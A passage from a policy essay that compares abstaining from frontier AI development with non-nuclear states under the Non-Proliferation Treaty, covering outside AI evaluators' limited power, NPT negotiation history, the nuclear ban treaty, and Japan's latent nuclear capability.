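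The institute's standing with companies comes from expertise rather than legal power. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the institute could not verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Companies also had no duty to act on its advice. A state institute without powers of inspection can therefore be in much the same position as METR.

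The institute is good evidence that a government can understand frontier AI without training it, but weaker evidence that every government could. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the institute can hire people nearby who have worked on frontier models. A country without such people would have to persuade experts to move there.

### What evaluators can't do

An evaluator can report publicly that a model may have crossed a threshold, but someone else decides whether to stop development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its conduct, but METR has no such power at Anthropic, and Transluce can appeal only to OpenAI's executives and the board committee.

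Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

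METR's ties to Anthropic haven't stopped it from publicly criticising two of the company's risk reports. But in both cases it agreed that the risk was low, and its criticism didn't require Anthropic to delay anything. Independence will be harder to maintain when an evaluator believes a model is too dangerous to train further and the company disagrees. Anthropic could then decline to renew METR's access, so METR would have to weigh speaking candidly against being able to examine the next model.

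Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. If most of the money comes through such contracts, AI companies will largely decide which evaluators grow.

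Evaluators also need people who know how developers train frontier models, and most of those people learned it by helping to train them. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and Benton came from Anthropic. If every cautious researcher had followed Bengio's advice from the start of their career, METR and the British institute would have had fewer experts to hire. Some people who refuse to build frontier models therefore currently rely on skills that others learned by building them. This dependence may weaken as the field grows, because evaluators can learn a good deal from open-weight models and from their time inside the companies.

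### Who opens the door?

Defenders of staying at the frontier can reply that METR saw Anthropic's data only because Anthropic gave it access. A developer indifferent to safety might have refused, leaving evaluators knowing little more than the public. Altman also matched Anthropic's September commitment the same day, which is one of the better examples of a race to the top.

But developers also have reasons other than conscience to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI had let METR look into the Hugging Face incident in August, before either chief executive made his promise, and it had good reason to want a credible outsider's account of what went wrong. Governments, staff and the press can all embarrass a company that refuses to let evaluators in. A company can also admit them without being the leader or the most careful developer, so the argument doesn't justify training ever more powerful models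 just to give evaluators something to examine.

The law could require developers to admit outside evaluators, so that access no longer depended on consent. Banks can't turn their examiners away, and the examiners aren't expected to run a bank themselves. The European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, and Amodei wants American legislation to include embedded evaluators. Until the United States has such a law, METR's influence depends on at least one frontier developer being willing to admit it. If every willing developer stopped building, METR could have no current model to examine, even if it kept its independence and expertise.

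## Non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

METR can examine Anthropic's models only while Anthropic agrees. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a legal right to enter power stations and laboratories, but chiefly in countries that have agreed not to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires those countries to open their nuclear materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but places no such duty on the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers.

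In return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, non-nuclear states hoped for a say over which other countries get them, and they have had a good deal of influence over that. They also hoped for a say over what happens to the weapons that already exist, but they have had very little.

### The terms

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or receive them, and under Article III they accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody is diverting civilian material to weapons. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) points out that this commits the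 nuclear states to negotiate but not to reach an agreement.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. France and China stayed out of the negotiations and joined only in 1992, but they already qualified under this definition. Countries that built the bomb early enough therefore got a lasting legal privilege, which supports the view that builders benefit from the rules.

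Most of the treaty's 191 parties could never have built a bomb, so they gave up little by signing. Far fewer states had a choice. According to the Briefing Book, those thought capable in the mid-1960s of building a bomb within ten years were Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. Few of them abstained purely on principle. Several had American protection, and Sweden did years of weapons research before deciding against a bomb.

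### Ireland's four attempts

Ireland could not build a bomb and belonged to no alliance. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to consider the danger of more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. He withdrew his first draft after most Western states declined to support it. The Soviet bloc abstained on his 1959 version and the United States on his 1960 version, but in December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted his fourth version. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire them. Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are close to this wording.

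Ireland won every government's vote for a text that required the nuclear powers to change very little. The word "control" helped, because a ban on giving up control of nuclear weapons still allowed the United States to keep its weapons in allied countries under American guard.

Doyle (2026), in *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, traces the treaty back to Aiken's resolutions and notes that Ireland was the first country to sign it. Doyle is an Irish diplomat, but this is a fair history of the idea. Whether Ireland caused the treaty is less clear, because by the mid-1960s both superpowers wanted one for their own reasons. The Americans feared that a nuclear-armed ally could drag them into a war, and after China's first test in 1964 the Soviet Union faced the prospect of several nuclear neighbours. They privately settled the wording of Articles I and II, basing it on American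 law. Ireland had put the question on the agenda years earlier and found a formula that nobody opposed, but it did not write the treaty.

### What the non-aligned states won and lost

The formal negotiations took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen countries chaired jointly by the superpowers. Eight members belonged to neither superpower's alliance, including India, Mexico, Egypt and Sweden. In 1965 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, a set of principles for the treaty that called for "an acceptable balance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states.

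The drafts that the superpowers submitted in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed a binding article on it, and by January 1968 the draft contained one, Article VI. This is probably the clearest influence that states without nuclear weapons had on the text. India and Mexico also wanted a list of priorities, beginning with a ban on nuclear tests. The test ban came first in the preamble, but Article VI has no clear order of priorities and no deadline.

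The non-nuclear states failed to get the security guarantees they wanted in the treaty. They wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to attack them with nuclear weapons, and to help them if someone else did. The United States did not want to make either promise. NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first in a European ground war, including on the territory of Soviet allies that had none. A duty to help any state under nuclear attack could also have brought the United States into conflict with Israel. The nuclear powers instead offered a Security Council resolution, which some states thought merely restated the UN Charter. India gave the lack of guarantees in the treaty as one of its reasons for refusing to sign.

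West Germany and Italy got more. They doubted that American protection would last and did not want to renounce the bomb permanently, while American officials worried that they and Japan might stay out of the treaty. Negotiating mostly with the Americans and inside NATO, they obtained a conference after five years to review the treaty and a vote after 25 years on whether to extend it. So the allies that could plausibly have built a bomb changed the treaty's duration, while most of the non-aligned states, which could not have built one, had to settle for general promises. India, the exception, could build a bomb but did not get what it wanted, and it stayed out of the treaty.

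### Who else gets the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Doyle counts India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as the only newcomers since the treaty took effect in 1970, and believes there would have been many more without it. The count is rough, since Israel probably had a weapon before 1970 and South Africa later built several and destroyed them, but the total is still far below what Kennedy feared.

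The treaty was only part of the reason that states stayed non-nuclear. American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and American security guarantees made a bomb less attractive to West Germany. But the treaty gave other countries a legal basis for acting against a party that violated it, and it let non-nuclear states reassure one another. Sweden had less need of a bomb if West Germany was not building one. By 1995, according to the Briefing Book, many thought that the non-nuclear states gained more security from the treaty than the nuclear ones did.

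Industrial countries without the bomb pressed for inspections that would interfere as little as possible with their power stations and give the nuclear powers no commercial advantage. The resulting system covered materials that governments had declared. Inspectors spent most of their effort on Canada, West Germany and Japan, while Iraq, also a party to the treaty, was secretly trying to make material for a bomb. Governments negotiated wider powers to look for undeclared activity only after inspectors uncovered the full extent of the Iraqi programme in 1991. The IAEA's board approved those powers in 1997.

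The right to peaceful technology also had limits. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to restrain sales of plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. France then stopped helping Pakistan and South Korea build plutonium plants. Many non-aligned states suspected a conspiracy to deny them their rights under Article IV. Canada, Japan and West Germany helped found the group even though they had no nuclear weapons. They could influence the spread of nuclear weapons because they had reactors and equipment that other countries wanted to buy.

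### The vote of 1995

The non-nuclear states had more leverage at the treaty's 25-year extension vote than at any time before or since. The nuclear powers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, and the decision needed a majority of the parties. Some non-aligned states favoured limited extensions so that they could demand progress on disarmament at each renewal.

South Africa helped to arrange a compromise. Its apartheid government had secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Nelson Mandela's government, which took office in 1994, supported an indefinite extension tied to agreed principles for judging progress on disarmament. No other country had built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all, which gave South African diplomats unusual authority. But other governments would have listened to Mandela's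 anyway, because the country had just ended apartheid. A safer conclusion is that the weapons had brought South Africa no standing in the treaty's affairs, since other African states had for years used the review conferences to attack its nuclear programme.

The parties made the treaty permanent. In exchange, they adopted principles and objectives that included a test-ban treaty by 1996, and agreed to meet more often to check on progress. The Arab states, which were losing the power to threaten the treaty's survival over Israel's nuclear weapons, got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Some of the non-nuclear negotiators called the outcome "permanence with accountability".

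The treaty became permanent at once, so the non-nuclear states lost leverage they could have used again, and they had no way to enforce the promises they got in return. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate refused to ratify it and it has still not come into force. Negotiations on ending the production of bomb material have never got going, and the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist.

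The non-nuclear states won their strongest written commitments at the next conference, in 2000. Seven of them, including Ireland, Mexico, Egypt and South Africa, negotiated privately with the five nuclear powers as the New Agenda Coalition. When the talks stalled, Britain and the United States offered to accept the draft as it stood if the coalition would, and the others agreed. The draft contained thirteen steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. But the steps were politically rather than legally binding. One called for preserving the treaty that limited missile defences, which the United States left in 2002.

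The 2005 conference failed after weeks of argument about procedure, partly because the United States would not accept an agenda that referred to the promises made in 2000. The parties agreed on an action plan in 2010. They failed again in 2015, when the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

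The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended, Washington and Moscow signed treaties, and nuclear powers retired weapons they no longer wanted. Non-nuclear states asked for reductions throughout, including in years when the arsenals grew.

Non-nuclear states also have little hope of forcing disarmament talks through the courts. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate on disarmament. The International Court of Justice could take up only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, and in 2016 it dismissed all three without ruling on whether those countries had broken the law. By contrast, a non-nuclear state that breaks its promises can end up before the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers recognized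 by the treaty hold vetoes.

### New York, May 2026

In 2000, Ireland's coalition obtained a promise from the nuclear powers to abolish their weapons. Before the 2026 conference, Ireland made a more modest request, asking them to publish reports on what they were doing about disarmament and discuss them with the other states.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without agreement. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the biggest obstacle was a line stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.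 The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

By then the draft contained little of value to the non-nuclear states. The five nuclear powers criticised one another's arsenals in public, but Flatoff and Kimball write that the five worked together to remove specific commitments. The draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, which included criticism of the expansion of arsenals, language on not using nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The non-nuclear states had understood the 1995 bargain to rest on that last principle.

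The non-nuclear states won one argument. The United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the text, but most of the other parties kept it in. The final draft would also have given the non-nuclear states the discussion they wanted of the nuclear powers' reports. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept that draft, which suggests that it would have found the obligations light.

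Consensus gives every party a veto, including the weakest. A non-nuclear state can therefore block a text, as Iran helped to do, but it cannot use the veto to make a nuclear power disarm. The treaty remains in force, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

Many non-nuclear states had given up on consensus years before. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and a network of campaigners pressed for a complete ban. Supporters then negotiated it at a UN conference that could decide by majority vote, so that no nuclear power could block the result, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

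The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. According to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*, 122 countries voted in favour, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The parties promise never to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Sanders-Zakre (2017) reported in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* that the nuclear powers and their allies dismissed the treaty as irrelevant and possibly dangerous.

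The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reports that 99 countries, more than half the world's total, had signed or joined it by September 2025. Tonga has since become the hundredth, according to The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*.

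Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the number of warheads available for use at 9,745 at the start of 2026, 473 more than in 2017, when 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Rivalry between the nuclear powers probably explains the increase, so the higher number doesn't show that the ban backfired. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and none appears to have given up any warheads because of it.

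The treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with a South African diplomat presiding. They adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). They agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Because none of them had nuclear weapons, they could agree more easily than the parties to the older treaty.

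So far the ban's effects have been legal and moral. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The ban also divides the countries that have no nuclear weapons. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 33 of them that rely on an ally's weapons. Of these, 29 are in Europe, which accounts for three quarters of the opposition to the ban. These governments defend the policy of having nuclear weapons because they depend on it.

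### The precedent of landmines

The ban's supporters had reason to think that a treaty could work without the great powers. Canada led the negotiations for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, together with other middle-sized states and a large campaign. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most of the world's producers stopped making the mines, and the parties have destroyed more than 55 million. The United States hardly used them for three decades, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

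The landmine treaty's success is closer to principled abstention than most of the nuclear record, because many of the countries that wrote the treaty had mines to destroy. Italy had been a major exporter. The nuclear ban's supporters had no warheads to give up, so they could argue for disarmament but could not set an example by disarming. Armies could also replace landmines with other weapons at moderate cost, but governments with nuclear weapons tend to regard them as the final guarantee of their survival.

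Even the landmine treaty has started to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't allow a country at war to leave. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. These governments decided that it made little sense to renounce mines when Russia had never renounced them and was using them in Ukraine. Most of the treaty's other parties have stayed in, so the norm has survived, but it was weakest in the countries where giving up mines carried the most military risk.

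### India and Ukraine

India stayed out of the NPT, tested more nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 2008 obtained much of what the treaty offers to states that give up such weapons. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had sold nuclear technology to countries outside the treaty only if those countries put all their nuclear material under safeguards. At the urging of the United States, the group made an exception for India, which agreed to safeguards on its civilian plants and kept its weapons.

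Ireland, Austria, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland held out for conditions on India's 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. The group decides by consensus, so any of them could have stopped the exemption. They gave way under heavy American pressure after India restated its moratorium on testing. Fifty years after Aiken's first non-proliferation resolution, Ireland could have vetoed one of the most important exceptions to the rules, but judged the consequences too serious. India still has no seat in the group and no legal status as a nuclear power, but a country deciding in 2008 whether to forgo nuclear weapons could see that a large enough market might win forgiveness for building them.

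Ukraine's experience is a harsher warning. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT. On 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances, including a promise to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

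The weapons Ukraine gave up were not simply a working deterrent, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time, money and a tolerance for isolation to take control of them. In exchange, Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and American aid. But the security assurances did not oblige anyone to defend it, and one of the countries that signed them later attacked it. A state that abstains in return for protection has to establish what the protector must do, and the non-aligned states had tried and failed to get a satisfactory commitment in 1968.

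### Does the bomb help a country get its way?

Nuclear weapons may not let their owners dictate to other states, so the weak record of non-nuclear states on disarmament may need another explanation. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to do something, such as hand over territory. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats by other states about a third. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective.

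*Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) argues that a threat to use nuclear weapons over a limited demand is hard to believe, because carrying it out would do the state enormous political damage and might destroy whatever it wanted to gain. Nuclear weapons are better suited to deterring an attack, where the threat is easier to believe.

Other researchers disagree. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) that nuclear states tended to do better in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that when both sides had nuclear weapons, the one with the larger arsenal usually won. The studies define winning differently, and nuclear states may enter harder disputes, so it isn't settled whether nuclear weapons help states win crises.

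The finding matters less for influence over norms than it first seems to, because a country that can't coerce others with its nuclear weapons may still be able to decide whether to keep them. The nuclear powers got their way over the NPT without threatening to use their weapons. They wrote its central articles, set a cut-off date that suited them and promised only to negotiate on disarmament. No agreement on their arsenals could work without them, and they could refuse to join one.

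### How far the comparison carries to AI

A state without a frontier developer could rely on an ally's AI models, much as Germany relies on American nuclear weapons. But the American export controls of June 2026 showed how unreliable this arrangement would be without a firm promise of access. The European record also suggests that a protected state may end up defending its protector's policies. A company that stops building has no protector, since nobody guarantees that its rivals will be careful on its behalf.

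Inspectors can weigh uranium, and there is a measurable difference between its permitted and forbidden uses. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons usually need more than 90 per cent. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because enriching uranium from its natural 0.7 per cent to 13.5 per cent takes as much work as going from there to 90. Japan, for example, has kept an advanced civilian programme within the rules.

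Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks AI could in some ways be easier to control than nuclear technology. Its data centres are hard to hide, and many of the steps in making its chips can be done by only one to three companies in the world, whereas each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made concentrated computing power less important. Open-weight models are a further problem because anyone can download them, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

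The nuclear bargain also depended on being able to share benefits, such as electricity from reactors, without sharing the weapon. A frontier AI model that helps a biologist may also be able to help a terrorist, so an equivalent of Article IV would probably have to offer supervised use of the models instead of the means to make them.

States own the nuclear arsenals, while private companies have built most frontier AI. An abstaining company is worse off than an abstaining state in that it would have no vote at a review conference. But everyone who doesn't build benefits from the fact that governments can regulate companies. No government can order Russia to give up its warheads, but the United States could pass a law that binds Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The failure of Article VI is therefore a poor guide to what outsiders can achieve within a country that hosts developers, and a better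 guide to what they can expect from a rival government that has decided to race.

No one has offered AI abstainers anything like the NPT. States that gave up the bomb got other states' promises to do the same, access to civilian technology and at least a commitment to negotiate about the existing arsenals. A company or country that gives up frontier AI today gets none of these. Belfield proposes allowing only countries that accept international safeguards to import the most advanced chips. That would usefully reward governments for regulating developers, but it would give nothing extra to those that choose not to build. If builders offer abstainers a bargain, the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 is a reason to insist that the new bargain expire unless the builders have kept their side.

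## Japan's latent nuclear capability

The nuclear powers risked little when they disappointed countries that could not have built a bomb. Japan probably could build one within about two years, and its allies and rivals know it. If this makes them more willing to listen to Japan, an abstainer could keep some of a builder's influence as long as others believed it could build too.

### What Japan has and what it lacks

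Japan's Cabinet Office reported in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) that the country owned about 44.4 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities had paid for the separation. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock would be enough for more than 1,200. Most of that stock is mixed with uranium, which Japan would first have to remove. The plutonium is also reactor-grade, which makes a reliable weapon harder to design but not impossible.

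Japan also enriches uranium at Rokkasho. It began building a large reprocessing plant there in 1993, and the plant was still under construction in October 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025). An older reprocessing plant at Tokai has closed, and Japan separated no plutonium in 2025. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, also list the country's wealth, conventional forces and space rockets among the factors that make a bomb technically plausible.

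The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude nuclear device within a year. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* notes that some analysts think two years is more realistic, while others think it would take less than six months. A force that could survive an attack would require far more than a single crude device. Japan has no tested warhead, no missile designed to carry one and no obvious test site. It would also struggle to keep a weapons programme secret, because IAEA inspectors check its nuclear sites. In June 2026 the IAEA reported no sign that Japan had diverted any material.

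Montgomery and Yoshihara think the months or years Japan spent building a bomb would be the most dangerous. China could respond with trade restrictions, pressure on disputed islands or even a strike on the programme. Even with a bomb, Japan would still face China's arsenal of about 600 warheads. It would therefore need American protection while it built weapons meant to reduce its dependence on that protection.

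### From the three principles to the NPT

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Eisaku Sato, who became Japan's prime minister the following month, told the American ambassador that Japan ought to have the bomb if China did. In January 1965, as Military Strategy Magazine recounts, President Johnson gave Sato the first explicit American promise to protect Japan with nuclear as well as conventional weapons. Sato's remark may have helped secure that promise, but Japan didn't yet have a commercial reactor. The United States had also promised in 1960 to defend Japan, and the Chinese test gave it good reason to reassure its Asian allies.

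In 1967 Sato declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. These commitments became the three non-nuclear principles. Kuramitsu (2026), in *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*, writes that between 1968 and 1970 Sato secretly explored whether Japan could and should develop the means to make its own nuclear weapons. The studies concluded that it could produce a few plutonium bombs but that doing so would alarm its neighbours, cost a great deal and divide the public. They are good evidence that Japan considered the option and turned it down, which few non-nuclear states have done.

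Sato was negotiating at the time for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had controlled since 1945. Washington gave the islands back in 1972, without the nuclear weapons it had kept there. The political scientist Tristan Volpe counts the return as a success for latent capability. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), he writes that officials in Tokyo had threatened to keep their civil nuclear programme free of restrictions unless they got the islands back. Kuramitsu gives nearly the opposite explanation for the removal of the weapons, crediting strong anti-nuclear feeling in Japan.

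Both could be true, since a government can warn an ally about both its own hawks and its own pacifists. But the United States had other reasons to give way. It wanted to keep its bases, and from 1970 either country could end the security treaty that allowed them. In return, it also got a secret agreement in 1969 that could have let nuclear weapons back into Okinawa in an extreme emergency.

The NPT offers stronger evidence that latent capability brings influence. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, after securing inspections no more intrusive than Western Europe's. The treaty was meant above all to bind countries that could build a bomb, so Japan's signature mattered more than that of a country that could not. This gave Japan influence over a safety norm, though it used that influence mainly to lighten its own obligations.

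Kuramitsu believes there has been no prospect of a Japanese bomb since the ratification. If foreign governments believed this too, latent capability could hardly explain anything Japan gained afterwards.

### The dispute over Tokai

In 1977 Japan had almost finished building a reprocessing plant at Tokai with French help. It wanted to extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel, which required American consent. President Carter had just postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and was trying to discourage it elsewhere, partly because of India's nuclear test three years earlier.

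Japanese officials replied that a country with almost no oil needed plutonium as fuel, and that the NPT entitled them to peaceful technology. They also complained that Washington tolerated reprocessing in West Germany. The American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned Carter that a refusal could damage the alliance. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years. During that time Japan would postpone a plant for converting the plutonium and study methods that would leave it mixed with uranium. Washington extended its consent several times, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave consent in advance for thirty years.

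Japan thus kept its latent capability, but not by threatening to build a bomb. Even a hint of that would have confirmed Carter's worst fears about plutonium. Japan's alliance with the United States and its economic weight explain more, though being an ally was not enough for South Korea, which had to give up its planned French plant. South Korea had a secret weapons programme and only a contract for a plant, whereas Japan had a far larger economy and a plant that was nearly ready to run. Carter would have had to make Japan abandon a plant it had already paid for.

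### A threat and a promise at once

A country that bargains with its ability to build a bomb has to convince others that it will build one if they refuse its demand and that it won't if they agree. Volpe argues that the closer a country gets to a bomb, the more believable its threat becomes, but the harder it is to persuade anyone that a concession will make it stop.

Suppose that a demand succeeds only if the other side believes both the threat and the promise, and that the two beliefs are independent.

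| What the country can do | Chance others believe the threat | Chance others believe the promise | Chance they believe both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run reactors only | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Make bomb material | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Finish a bomb in weeks | 95% | 20% | 19% |

The best position in this example is in the middle, which Volpe calls a "sweet spot" and finds corresponds in practice to the ability to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"* (2023) summarises his book, which tests the idea on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. Four cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but Volpe chose countries that had tried to use their latent capability, so we can't infer from them how often it helps countries that merely have it.

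Japan can make its promise not to build nuclear weapons unusually believable because it discloses how much plutonium it holds that could be used in bombs. It has published an account of its separated plutonium every year since 1994, in more detail than international guidelines require. The latest account reports a 3.2-kilogram difference between the recorded and measured stocks at its reprocessing plants, which can come from measurement error or powder sticking to equipment.

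### What the statistics show

The most favourable evidence comes from Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024). Fuhrmann and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries since the 1940s. He then examined how relations between pairs of rival states changed after one of them acquired such a plant, measured by how similarly they voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He used matching and weighting to find comparable pairs, and compared changes over time rather than levels.

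When the newly latent state showed restraint by not racing for a bomb, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more alike over at least the next six years, but when it was racing, they moved 10 to 32 per cent further apart. Fuhrmann also finds that restrained latent states had fewer international crises and deterred rivals from building nuclear weapons, and that American allies among them eventually received more American troops. States that raced were more likely to face preventive attacks and arms races.

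He suggests three ways a country without nuclear weapons could deter others. It could threaten to build a bomb if provoked, threaten to build one and use it later in the same war, or come so close to having one that nobody was sure it didn't. Two former Japanese defence ministers have described their country's capability as a deterrent, and a defence official once said that Japan would start building weapons if a North Korean missile struck its soil. But politicians have an obvious reason to describe their country's existing capability as useful.

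*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared measures of latent capability with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely to be targeted in military disputes, but they were more likely to face American sanctions. Part of the disagreement may come from how each study groups countries. If restraint helps and racing hurts, as Fuhrmann finds, an average across all latent states could easily show no benefit.

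Fuhrmann classified countries by what they were doing, but deterrence depends on what their rivals believed, and officials in a single government often disagree about that. He acknowledges this weakness and treats his case studies as the stronger evidence. Restraint and good relations may also have a common cause, since a state that feels secure enough to show restraint is likely to get on better with its neighbours anyway.

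Most latent states had not abstained on principle either. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) identifies 32 countries that had ever had latent capability. Only five of them had never had a weapons programme, while seventeen had run one without building a bomb and ten had built one.

It is unclear whether the United States was responding to its allies' nuclear capability or to their importance. Whitlark and Mehta say that Japan received significant American military and economic help after 1972 because it kept an open civilian programme. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) later found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states with open, laboratory-scale plants. But by 1972 Japan had one of the world's largest economies and hosted some of America's most important bases, so it would surely have had American attention without any plutonium. Japan's case also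 doesn't fit the finding about troops very well, since American forces there shrank during the 1970s as the war in Vietnam ended.

Japan's dependence on the United States also explains why a threat to build nuclear weapons may be hard to carry out. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* presents evidence that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries that rely on American trade and protection from starting weapons programmes, because they have the most to lose. Few rich countries depend on the United States more than Japan does. Japan's latent capability may give Washington a reason to protect it, but Washington can also use that dependence to deter Japan from building a weapon.

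### The argument over the principles in 2026

The current Japanese debate is mostly about American weapons. The third of Japan's non-nuclear principles, which bars nuclear weapons from entering the country, has always been the weakest. In 1960 Japan and the United States secretly agreed that American ships could carry nuclear weapons through Japanese waters without prior consultation. A new American sea-launched nuclear missile, due in the early 2030s, would make the principle awkward for both governments again, because submarines carrying it would probably call at Japanese ports.

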